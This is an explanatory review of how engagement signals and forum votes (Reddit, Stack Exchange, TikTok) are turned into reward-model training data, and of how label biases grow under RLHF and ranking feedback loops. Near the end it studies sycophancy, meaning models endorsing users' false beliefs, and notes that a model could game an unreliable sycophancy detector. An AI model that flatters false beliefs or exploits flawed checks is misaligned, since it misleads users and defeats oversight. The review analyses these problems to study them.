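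SEISMIC predicts the final number of retweets well, with a median error of 15% after an hour for tweets from 2011 with at least 50 retweets. But it uses the same reaction-time curve, φ, for every post. Zhao and colleagues fitted this curve to 15 tweets by accounts with huge followings. It is flat for five minutes and then falls slowly, so about half of all reactions come within roughly half an hour. This is close to the median delay in the #Tarifazo data, but in SEISMIC the delays don't depend on what a post says. Any effect of agreement ends up in p, together with the post's quality, the time of day and the shape of the network.

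*Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter* (2018) presents a later model that predicts popularity more accurately than SEISMIC, but predicting the total number of shares more accurately doesn't show why each person shared.

The model with the most promising structure doesn't use delays at all. Kang and Lerman (2015), in *VIP*, predict whether a user will share a link from three quantities:

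expected sharing = visibility × (personal relevance + fitness)

Visibility is the chance that a user sees an item in the feed. Fitness is the item's appeal to everyone who sees it, and personal relevance is the match between the item's topics and the user's interests. Suppose two users each share 2% of the links that reach their feeds. If one sees half of her links and the other sees a tenth, the first shares 4% of the links she sees and the second shares 20%. A model without visibility would treat them as equally interested.

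Kang and Lerman tested VIP on tweets with links from November 2011 to July 2012. For each user, the model ranked links that friends had shared, and its top three included 30% of the links the user went on to share. Ranking by personal relevance alone found 17%, by fitness alone 16%, and at random 12%. Similar share counts can also have different causes under the model. Two YouTube links each got a little over 140 shares, although one had about twice the expected visibility of the other.

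The estimates of visibility are crude. Kang and Lerman didn't know how often people visited Twitter, so they assumed 38 visits for every post a user wrote. Someone who reads Twitter every day but seldom posts would count as a rare visitor. Visibility in the model also varies only between users, so if the platform promotes a particular link, the model attributes the extra shares to the link's fitness or relevance.

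Personal relevance is closer to cognitive congruence than anything in SEISMIC, because it describes how a particular user responds to a particular item. But a match in topics, like the match in words that Guan and colleagues measured, doesn't show agreement. If supporters and opponents of a policy shared different links, the model could learn to separate them, but without a measure of their opinions, nobody could tell whether it had learned agreement or something else.

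| Model | Exposure | Non-sharers | Fit between user and post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model of #Tarifazo | Not recorded | Left out | Keywords and outlets, estimated separately for each camp |
| Lee and colleagues | Clock starts at the request | In a separate model | Not used to predict the delay |
| SEISMIC | Estimated from follower counts | Only as part of a total | Left out |
| VIP | Estimated from posting habits and number of friends | Included, with a low weight | Topics |

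None of these models can identify congruence from delays. A cure model with competing events could, if it used real exposure times and an independent measure of each user's views. Calvo and Aruguete's survey experiment had most of the data this requires, and a version with many tweets and an agreement rating for each would let researchers estimate b and c separately.

### Dwell time and watch time

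Dwell time, or how long a post stays on a user's screen, avoids two of these problems. It is measured from the moment of exposure, and it is recorded even for people who share nothing. But people also spend time on posts they don't endorse.

In *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement* (2022), Lin, Pennycook and colleagues showed each of 628 Americans 120 real posts in a mock feed. Another group rated the posts, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for credibility and sensationalism. They subtracted the time each person needed to click "like" or "share" from the dwell time, so that clicking didn't count as attention.

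People spent about 36% longer on posts that they liked or said they would share. But when a post was one standard deviation more sensational, people spent about 4% longer on it, while the odds that they liked or shared it were about 20% lower. People spent slightly less time on more credible posts but liked and shared them more. The sharing was hypothetical, and the differences in dwell time linked to sensationalism and credibility were small. Still, a developer who used dwell time as a label would favour sensational posts that the same people were less willing to endorse.

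Video platforms rely heavily on watch time. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) notes that longer videos allow longer watch times, so a model trained on unadjusted times may favour them. Dividing watch time by video length can instead favour short videos. Someone who watches all of a 20-second video and 60 seconds of a three-minute one has spent three times as long on the second but completed only a third of it.

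Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, treat this as a censoring problem:

observed watch time = the smaller of the time the user wanted to watch and the video's length

A person who finishes a 30-second video may have seen enough or may have wanted to watch for several more minutes. In two datasets from Chinese video platforms, people who watched a video to the end liked or forwarded it more often when it was longer. Finishing a short video is therefore weaker evidence of interest than finishing a long one.

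Predicting watch time more accurately doesn't necessarily give a better measure of interest. In *DADF*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a correction that reduced watch-time prediction error at the Chinese video company Kuaishou by 12.57% and, in one test, raised the average time spent per device by 0.649%. They state that their method doesn't estimate interest independently of a video's length.

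Google's researchers are trying to separate the two. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, built a model for YouTube Shorts that predicts watch time, likes, dislikes and other signals in two parts:

prediction = baseline from video length, user habits and session + remainder for this user and video

Training rewards the remainder only for predicting behaviour that the baseline can't. The remainder has three components: how much people watch, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out the second, because a strong tendency to react isn't evidence of preference if the reaction could be hostile.

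In a 14-day test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. It also predicted likes and dislikes better than the old system, but it was slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video. Chang and colleagues attribute this to how the old system made its predictions, which relied on people finishing short videos more often. Their explanation is plausible, because the new model did better on videos longer than a minute and worse on shorter ones.

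The correction removes much of the effect of length and habit, but not the effect of agreement. A viewer who enjoys a political video because it confirms an existing belief will still give it a high score.

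## How are votes and likes turned into data for reward models?

Almost every method pairs two replies to the same post and labels the one with more votes as better. The methods differ mainly in which pairs they throw away. Several drop pairs in which the higher-voted reply had more time to collect votes, and one uses records of how often people viewed each item. None of them removes the advantage a reply gets from saying what the audience already believes.

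### Raw vote counts

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built an early large dataset of this kind for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). To get more out of small, expensive sets of human comparisons, they first trained models on millions of pairs from public websites, and then on the smaller sets. They call the first stage preference model pre-training.

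Each answer on Stack Exchange got a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, + 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total scored −1. The team then sampled two answers with different scores from each question. The score is logarithmic, so each extra point takes about twice as many votes, and rounding removes many pairs with similar vote counts. For example, answers with 40 and 39 upvotes both score 5, so they can't form a pair. An answer with 12 upvotes scores 4 and ranks below the one with 40, but if the asker accepted it, it gains a point and the two can no longer be paired.

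The bonus for an accepted answer gives extra weight to the person who had the problem and may have tried the solution. But that person may accept the first answer that works, which rewards speed. For Reddit, the team used a list of forums they considered high in quality and labelled whichever of two comments had more upvotes as better.

The paper's dataset includes 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. The paper describes no adjustment for when people posted their answers, so early answers keep any advantage they gained from having more time to collect votes.

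The extra stage helped models learn from small sets of human comparisons, but they also seem to have learned things from the websites that didn't carry over. When Askell and colleagues trained a model only on the preference labels, without also teaching it to imitate the better text, the results were typically worse than with no extra stage. They suspect that the model had learned trivial features such as length.

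Splitting each pair into two separate judgements, that one text is good and that the other is bad, also raised later accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 human comparisons and by 2 points with 5,000. The proposed explanation is that a model trained to rank texts as a forum does must unlearn part of that ranking before it can learn a different one.

### The timestamp rule

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset contains 385,563 pairs from 18 Reddit forums. The Stanford team kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. A later comment has had less time to collect votes, so its lead can't come from its age. (One line in the dataset's documentation gives the time order backwards, but the introduction and the data fields give it correctly.)

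Suppose the question about the sunken loaf gets four replies:

| Reply | Explanation | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The centre was underbaked | 9:05 | 40 |
| B | The dough rose for too long | 9:30 | 12 |
| C | The oven was too hot | 11:00 | 25 |
| D | The dough was too wet | 15:00 | 18 |

They form six possible pairs:

| Pair | Higher score | Later reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | Dropped |
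| A and C | A | C | Dropped |
| A and D | A | D | Dropped |
| B and C | C | C | Kept, with C as better |
| B and D | D | D | Kept, with D as better |
| C and D | C | D | Dropped |

Only two pairs remain, and neither includes Reply A, the most popular reply. Reply A may be the best of the four, or it may have 40 points because it came first.

The team also required every comment to have at least one net upvote and excluded comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question. A model trained on all 18 forums picked the winning comment in 72–73% of new pairs, and its accuracy on individual forums ranged from 65% to 80%. According to the documentation, a model trained on one forum will do poorly on an unrelated one. A later version, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds pairs from Stack Exchange and contains between 1 and 10 million examples.

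Other researchers sometimes treat these labels as a direct measure of helpfulness. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used the dataset as their "helpfulness" task and trained a reward model that reached 83.2% accuracy. That figure measures how well the model predicts which comment got more votes, not how often the winning comment helped anyone.

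### What the rule misses, and what it adds

The rule uses age as a stand-in for exposure, but a later comment can reach more people. Suppose reply B sinks down the page and 1,200 people see it, while reply C, posted later, rises and 2,500 see it. If 1% of readers upvote each one, B gets 12 votes and C gets 25. The rule keeps the pair and labels C as better, although readers liked the two equally. Herding has a similar effect, because C's later posting time does not cancel any extra votes that its first few votes attract.

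The rule also doesn't correct for voters favoring comments they agree with, because the same community votes on early and late replies. This matters most for forums about opinions, such as r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their views. It is one of the 18 forums and supplies about 11% of the pairs. If most voters there share a position, a comment defending it has an advantage whenever it is posted.

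The rule can even introduce a bias. Every winner is the later comment, so traits typical of later comments become associated with winning. Long comments, for example, take longer to write, so they may be posted later. Suppose that votes don't depend on length or age, but the longer comment is the later one in 65% of pairs. After the rule removes every pair in which the earlier comment won, the longer comment wins 65% of the remaining pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to prefer long comments even though the voters didn't.

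*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) built preference pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt. After the team applied the timestamp rule and required a clear gap in votes, the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs. The rule may have contributed to this, but readers may also just like longer stories, and the figure doesn't separate the two effects. The team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

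### Does the rule improve the labels?

The best evidence that a comment's timing affects its likes comes from TikTok. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ViCo*, found that later comments on a video received fewer likes on average. The paper describes its solution as debiasing the number of likes, but the researchers didn't adjust any counts. They used the same rule as the Stanford team and got 988,000 pairs from about 8,500 videos.

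Annotators then chose the more engaging comment in each of 500 pairs. A reward model trained with the rule matched the annotators' choices 80.4% of the time. One trained without it matched them 54.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

That is a large difference, and the annotators' judgements are separate from the likes. But the test may exaggerate it, because Sun and colleagues drew the 500 pairs from their comparison pairs, which they built so that the later comment is always the more popular one. A model that had learned to favour typical early comments would do especially badly on those. Engagement is also close to what likes measure, and a funny comment can be engaging but false.

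Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training small reward models on differently filtered data. Without the timestamp rule, accuracy levelled off at 65%, despite 395,000 training pairs. With the rule but without length balancing, it levelled off at 70% on 1.03 million pairs, and the model had a strong bias toward the longer story. A model trained on only 43,827 fully filtered pairs did better than both, and a larger model trained on the same pairs reached 78%.

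But the test pairs had gone through the same filters as the best training data. A model that always picks the longer story will score about 50% on a test with balanced lengths, even if readers prefer long stories. These results show that the filters change what a model learns, but they don't show that the model gets closer to recognising good writing.

Fein and colleagues also ran a more informative experiment with new stories. They had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and the worst. When 46 crowd workers compared these, they chose the one rated best 57% of the time and the one rated worst 41% of the time. So other readers shared some of the forum's taste, but the gap is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of a ranking.

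### Does a bigger gap mean a stronger preference?

An ordinary preference label ignores the size of the gap in votes. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, instead turn the two counts into a degree of preference:

P(A is better) = (votes for A + c) / (votes for A + votes for B + 2c)

The constant c is the number of imaginary votes added to each side, which keeps small counts from producing extreme values. With c set to 1, a score of 101 to 9 gives a label of 0.91, while 15 to 14 gives 0.52. For the loaf, 40 to 12 gives 0.76. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for that pair is smallest when the reward model's scores differ by about 1.15. With an ordinary label, which records only the winner, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart.

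Reddit users can vote for both replies, or for one without having seen the other, whereas the formula would suit a poll in which 52 people read both and each picked one. If one reply gets 40 votes and the other gets 12 only because more people saw the first, the right value is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.76.

Net scores also hide disagreement. A comment with 11 upvotes and no downvotes gets the same score as one with 500 upvotes and 489 downvotes. Cho and colleagues want to distinguish controversial pairs from clear ones, but a net score omits much of the information this requires.

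They tested the method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's answers to general prompts with those of the model before this training:

| Method | Win rate, smaller model | Win rate, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| Assuming a fixed 30% chance that any label is wrong | 49.6% | 52.1% |
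| Degrees of preference from Reddit scores | 57.1% | 55.4% |

On the larger model, most of the method's large gain over ordinary labels also appears with a fixed error rate, which uses no vote counts. Using the counts adds about three points to the fixed-rate result. On the smaller model, the method beats ordinary labels by only about one point. The margins of error are around 1.5 points, so Cho and colleagues have modest evidence that the size of a vote gap is useful.

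Other evidence is mixed on whether training on pairs with larger score gaps helps. The Stanford team recommends using pairs in which one comment has at least twice the score of the other. On data from a cooking forum, a model trained on such pairs, with at most five per post, predicted most test pairs better despite having less data. Wang and colleagues, who trained WorldPM on Stack Exchange votes, found almost no benefit from larger gaps. They grouped pairs by the difference in votes, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, and trained a model on each group. All four models agreed with human choices between chatbot answers about equally often (62.3% to 63.1%).

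The two teams measured vote gaps differently, which matters because a difference of 11 could mean 12 votes against 1 or 511 against 500. The Stanford team also tested its predictions against further Reddit votes, while Wang and colleagues used outside judgements. A large gap may be a good sign that similar replies will win votes on the same forum without showing that anyone else would prefer them.

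### Using records of views

In *Social Reward*, Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024) used non-public records from Picsart, a platform for editing and sharing images, to build about 3 million pairs of AI-generated images, each pair made from the same prompt. They counted remixes, in which someone reuses an image in their own edit, rather than likes.

An image counted as popular if it was in the top 1% by number of remixes, or if an influential artist on the platform had remixed it. It counted as unpopular if it had no remixes and enough views to make that meaningful. The view threshold was the number of views by which 99% of remixed images had received their first remix.

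A missing reaction is easier to interpret when an image has had many views. If one viewer in 1,000 remixes a typical image, the chance that nobody remixes it in 3,000 views is only about 5%. An image with no remixes after 3,000 views probably didn't appeal to people, but one with none after 20 views may just have been unlucky. All the images also appeared under the same Picsart profile, so none got a head start from its creator's followers.

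The control for exposure is stricter for unpopular images than for popular ones. Isajanyan and colleagues chose popular images by total remixes rather than remixes per view. An image that Picsart's search showed ten times as often as another could therefore reach the top 1% with only ordinary appeal. They also counted any image remixed by an influential artist as popular, so the artist's reputation affects the label.

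Remixes also measure something narrower than quality. This dataset had more prompts for backgrounds, flowers, interior design and fashion than other image datasets, and these are useful material for edits. A standard measure of how well an image matches its prompt picked the popular image only 51.9% of the time, while the team's own reward model picked it 69.7% of the time. Remixes therefore follow a pattern, but it has little to do with how well the image matches its prompt.

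### Comparing forums

WorldPM is the largest test of forum votes as training data. Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of replies from each of three forums. In each pair, they labelled the reply with more net votes as better, and on Stack Exchange they counted the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote. In their appendix on data construction, they examine vote margins and topics but describe no control for posting time.

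The table shows how often each model picked the better answer on five sets of tests. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Stack Exchange | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between chatbot answers (PPE-Human) | 62.8% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| Answers with a known solution (PPE-Objective) | 62.1% | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| Choices made mainly by GPT-4 (RMB) | 76.7% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| Mixed tests (RewardBench) | 84.4% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
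| Mixed tests (RM-Bench) | 72.5% | 60.9% | 60.7% |

Models trained on Stack Exchange data did best in every comparison, while those trained on Reddit data predicted people's choices only about five points better than guessing. One possible reason is that readers can check technical answers. But Wang and colleagues also trained separate models on mathematics, on programming and on Stack Exchange's other 170 or more sections, and the three did about equally well. This makes the subject alone a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out checking as a cause, because many of those other sections are technical too.

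The researchers attribute the gap between Reddit and Stack Exchange to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. Stack Exchange voters may also judge differently, or early replies may have a smaller advantage there. Applying the timestamp rule to both sets of pairs would show how much of the gap comes from posting time.

Cleaning the data with an existing reward model, by removing every pair in which that model gave the reply with fewer votes the higher score, raised the RewardBench result for Quora from 69.0% to 85.4%. For Stack Exchange, the result rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%, which fits the view that its votes were better to begin with.

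Wang and colleagues nevertheless decided against filtering. Models trained only on the Stack Exchange pairs that filtering discarded consistently scored the wrong answer higher, ranking the right one first in about 20% of RewardBench pairs or fewer. The team argues that the discarded votes reflect real human preferences rather than noise.

The experiment can't show this. The pairs were discarded because their labels contradict the existing reward model, so a model trained on them would learn to contradict it too, even if the votes were random. The team's stronger objection is that filtering trains the new model to copy the old one's judgements, including its mistakes.

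### Why didn't more votes help with matters of taste?

The team next trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The effect of more data depended on the kind of test:

| Kind of test | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting planted errors, or polished answers that miss the question | All three models improved |
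| Objective: choosing the correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and programming | The 72B model improved throughout, the 7B model on some tests, and the 1.5B model on none |
| Subjective: matching the preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No model improved, and some results got worse |

So votes on Stack Exchange contain a good deal of information about correctness, at least for a model large enough to extract it. The last row is puzzling.

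Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length, choosing correctly in 82% of pairs where the longer reply had won but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. With more training, the 57% rose while the 82% stayed about the same, so the model gradually stopped treating length as a sign of quality. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often choose longer answers with more formatting, and a model that no longer favors such answers scores lower on tests based on their judgments.

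To check this, the researchers combined the model's scores with measures of style:

adjusted difference = α × (difference in model scores) + β × (difference in style)

Here style means length and the use of lists, headings and bold text. α and β were chosen to fit each test's labels as well as possible. After this adjustment, the 72B model generally did better than the 7B model, though not on GPT-4's choices, so style had hidden some of the benefit of a larger model. Additional pairs still didn't improve the results, which means style hadn't been hiding a benefit from more data.

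The trained annotators' choices are the clearest evidence that style isn't the whole explanation. On their test, adjusting for style barely changed the results, yet more votes didn't help either. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that forum voters and the test judges disagree about things besides style.

Disagreement among the judges could also limit the results. If 70% of people prefer one answer in every pair, even a perfect model will match a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time. But the 7B model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs hadn't reached such a limit. It matched chatbot users' choices 62.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a 7B model trained on the same number of pairs from RLHFlow, a collection of preference data.

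Some of the worsening may only reflect growing confidence. Suppose a model picks the right answer 63% of the time. Its average loss is about 0.66 if its scores for the two answers differ by 0.5, but about 0.71 if they differ by 1.2, even though it makes no more mistakes. However, the constant α corrects for this by rescaling the scores, and more data still brought no improvement.

A bias in the votes would fit the whole pattern. Training on more pairs makes a model better at predicting what Stack Exchange users upvote. When a question has a correct answer, the votes and the test mostly favor the same answers. On matters of taste, the votes reflect what one community likes and which answers its members saw first, so more data may not help. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Training on pairs that pass the timestamp rule would show whether posting time matters, and training on the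 same kinds of questions from a different community would show the effect of the audience.

Training on other human comparisons afterwards can correct some of the mismatch. Wang and colleagues further trained their 72B model on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, and it matched chatbot users' choices 65.5% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a model that had not first been trained on forum votes. With the 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, the advantage of starting from votes shrank to less than one percentage point.

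## Why can a small bias in the labels grow during training?

A small bias can grow because some steps in training turn a slight preference into a near-certain choice. This can happen when votes are converted into labels, and again when a language model is trained to get a high reward. If a platform also uses engagement to decide which posts people see, each new batch of labels can be more biased than the last.

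### An example with two groups of voters

Suppose 70% of a forum's voters belong to group A and 30% to group B. Group A agrees with text x and disagrees with text y, and group B does the opposite. Text x has a quality of 0, and text y has a quality of 0.5. Each voter values a text at its quality plus 1 if they agree with it, or minus 1 if they disagree. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the chance that a voter who reads both texts will choose x.

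| Voters | Value of x | Value of y | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.818 |
| Group B | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.076 |

A randomly chosen voter picks x with probability 0.7 × 0.818 + 0.3 × 0.076, or about 0.595. A reward model trained on many such choices fits them best when it scores x above y by log(0.595/0.405), or about 0.385.

If voters had judged quality alone, x would have won only 38% of the time, and y would have scored 0.5 higher than x. Because voters also rewarded agreement, x ranks above y instead. To tie with x in this forum, y would need a quality lead of about 1.17, more than twice what it has.

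### How vote totals exaggerate a lean

The reward model in the example learned from individual choices, but a forum label usually records only which text got more votes. Suppose voters choose independently and the text with more votes gets the label "better". The last column shows the score gap that best fits a large number of such labels.

| Voters per pair | Chance that the label favours x | Score gap |
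|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 0.385 |
| 25 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 101 | 97% | 3.6 |
| 401 | more than 99.9% | 9.7 |

No voter likes x more in the last row than in the first. Adding voters cancels out individual errors but not a preference that most of them share, so the label becomes more consistently wrong.

Real vote totals should be less extreme, because voters influence one another and many see only one of the two texts. If everyone saw both texts, labels that record each text's share of the votes, like those of Cho and colleagues, would avoid the problem, because the target would stay at 0.595 however many people voted.

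*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a similar effect in data labelled by several people who share the same judgement but sometimes make mistakes. A model fitted to every label recovers the right probabilities. A model fitted only to each item's majority label still learns the right order, but its scores are too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of labellers. Quadrupling the number of labellers roughly doubles the gaps between scores. The gaps in the table grow faster because they come from a single pair, whereas Cheng and colleagues fit one scale to many items, including some on which labellers are almost evenly split.

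Their results also support using majority labels, which can indicate the right order more reliably when the fitted formula doesn't match how people choose. Majority labels help if labellers mostly make random mistakes, but not if most of them share the same bias.

Reward models trained on paid annotators' choices show some of this overconfidence. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley-Terry models on either majority labels or every annotator's label. For pairs on which annotators largely agreed, the majority-label model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning in one dataset, compared with 67% for the model trained on every label. In a second dataset, the figures were 75% and 72%. Using every label didn't fully solve the problem, because those models' predictions were still about as confident on pairs that divided the annotators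 as on pairs that didn't.

### How optimisation widens the gap

If a reward model scores x even slightly above y, a developer who generates both texts and keeps the one with the higher reward will keep x every time, although about 40% of voters chose y.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found such a gap for answers formatted as lists. In a sample of training pairs where only one answer was a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. Reward models trained on this data gave the list a higher score in 89.5% of test pairs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had rewritten the test answers to differ mainly in formatting, so even a small bonus for lists could decide the result. People also mostly preferred the lists in these tests. Across all five features studied, which included jargon and vagueness, a feature's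 strength had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

Training a language model against the reward has a more gradual effect, which depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty, the best possible solution gives each text a probability proportional to:

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

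For two texts, this means:

odds of x over y after training = starting odds × e^((r_x − r_y) / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write x and y, the gap of 0.385 leads to these results:

| β | Odds of x over y | Share of x among the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 to 1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 47 to 1 | 98% |

When β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, the language model reproduces the voters' split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the model exaggerates the split when β is below 1. They also consider a case in which 51% of people prefer one answer. Without any penalty, the best solution is to give that answer every time. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model would give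 the preferred answer about 60% of the time.

The effects of vote totals and optimisation multiply. With labels from 25 voters, the score gap is 1.6, and at β = 0.1 the odds become roughly ten million to one. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β is hard to interpret unless the scale of the rewards is known. A developer could offset inflated scores with a larger β, but this would also weaken the reward's influence where the reward is correct.

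Some developers use much smaller values of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two texts that were equally likely before training makes the higher-reward text more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

These figures describe a perfect solution, which real training doesn't reach. Stopping early limits the effect, although Xiao and colleagues note that the model is still moving toward a lopsided target. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the starting model wrote y 100 times as often as x, y would still be about twice as common after training at β = 0.1. In tests with the language model Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the starting probabilities of two answers to the same prompt were usually far apart, so equal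 starting probabilities are a special case.

A different proposed penalty makes the model's choices match the preferences in the reward. In the two-group example, it would hold x at 59.5%. This would stop the bias from growing, but the worse text would still be more common.

### When does agreement grow?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model more agreeable. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For a prompt with such a belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Their result is equivalent to:

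odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (M_agree / M_correct)

Here M_agree is the average of e^(reward / β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over its corrections. Agreement grows exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. When optimisation is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer is enough to tell whether agreement will grow.

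If the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.385 above every correction, training raises the rate of agreement to 27% at β = 1 and to 92% at β = 0.1. A starting rate of one in 1,000 rises to about 4.5% at β = 0.1, but a rate of zero stays at zero.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives great weight to answers with very high scores. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, so it becomes more common under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation (β = 0.1), the few corrections that score 3 outweigh all other answers, and agreement becomes less common.

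To trace the reward gap back to the labels, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction. If P is the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, their bias statistic is:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, B equals the gap in average reward. In that case, weak optimisation increases agreement when B is positive.

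Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative B. For example, if they win 60% of the time in 90% of the pairs but only 0.1% of the time in the other 10%, they win 54% overall, yet B is about −0.33. This happens because the few pairs in which they almost always lose lower the average reward more than the other pairs raise it.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

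penalty = β × log(M_agree / M_correct), or zero if this is negative

In the example with a constant gap, a penalty of 0.385 returns agreement to its starting rate of 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalized model is closest to the one ordinary training produces. The penalty doesn't make the model more accurate than it was at the start.

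The theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can fit any pattern and a perfectly optimised language model. The correction also requires developers to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. A language model trained against an unreliable detector could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a false belief indirectly. The paper doesn't test the correction in training.

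One study tests how often reward models score agreement higher than accuracy. For each of several thousand prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Public reward models gave the supportive answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The same reward model can therefore encourage agreement on some questions and correction on others. The two sets of instructions may have produced different tones, so some of the gap in scores could reflect a preference for encouraging language.

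### From individual raters to communities

The growth formula applies to any feature of a text, so "agrees with most of the forum's voters" can replace "agrees with the user". In the two-group example, B is then 0.385 for individual choices. For labels based on the totals of 101 voters, P is the chance that the label favours x, and B rises to 3.6.

The resulting bias would differ from sycophancy, though. A sycophantic model adapts to the user, so it may tell two people with opposite beliefs that they are both right. Votes from a single forum reward one side, so a model trained on them would lean toward the forum's view even when talking to someone who rejects it.

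A dataset from many forums could encourage sycophancy if each question's wording reveals which side its forum is on. The reward model could then learn to favour whatever the questioner seems to believe. This is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues study paid raters and don't test it.

Raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and this effect may be strongest when the prompt's author also judges the answers. If so, the extra credit that Askell and colleagues gave to Stack Exchange answers accepted by the asker could strengthen the bias. Other users' votes avoid this problem unless those users share the asker's mistake.

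The theory also fits mixed communities less well. With more than two texts, the combined votes may not follow the Bradley-Terry model even if each group's votes do. Shapira and colleagues show that a positive B still guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement if the fitted model's errors are small enough. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.385 allows an average error of about 3.5 percentage points.

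The correction is harder to apply to forum arguments, because many of them concern values or predictions, where nobody can classify an opinion as a false belief. Penalising every answer that agrees with the majority would also penalise answers where the majority is right.

### How ranking shapes the next labels

On a social platform, the bias can grow before anyone trains a language model. Suppose the platform first shows x and y equally often, and x gets about 1.47 times as many likes as y, the same ratio as in the voters' choices. The platform then shows each text in proportion to its likes in the previous round. In the second round, x gets 1.47 times as many views as y and therefore 1.47², or about 2.2, times as many likes. After ten such updates, x gets about 47 times as many views as y, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

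If the platform instead divided likes by views before each update, the growth would stop, but x would keep a steady 1.47-to-1 advantage.

*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) simulates a system that recommends research papers to cite. The system recommended fewer and fewer papers from other fields when it trained repeatedly on users' responses to its own recommendations, but the proportion stayed stable when training accounted for each paper's chance of being shown. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes simulations in which popular items became more popular and unpopular ones less so.

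Researchers rely on simulations because they rarely have access to a live platform, as *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) explains. The simulations show that a feedback loop can increase bias under certain assumptions about users, but not how large the effect is on Reddit or X. Real platforms also use signals other than likes to rank posts, and they favour new posts, which gives the loop less time to build up.

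A post that few people see generates little data, so if the system underestimates the post, it has few chances to correct the error. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends showing people some items whose appeal is uncertain.

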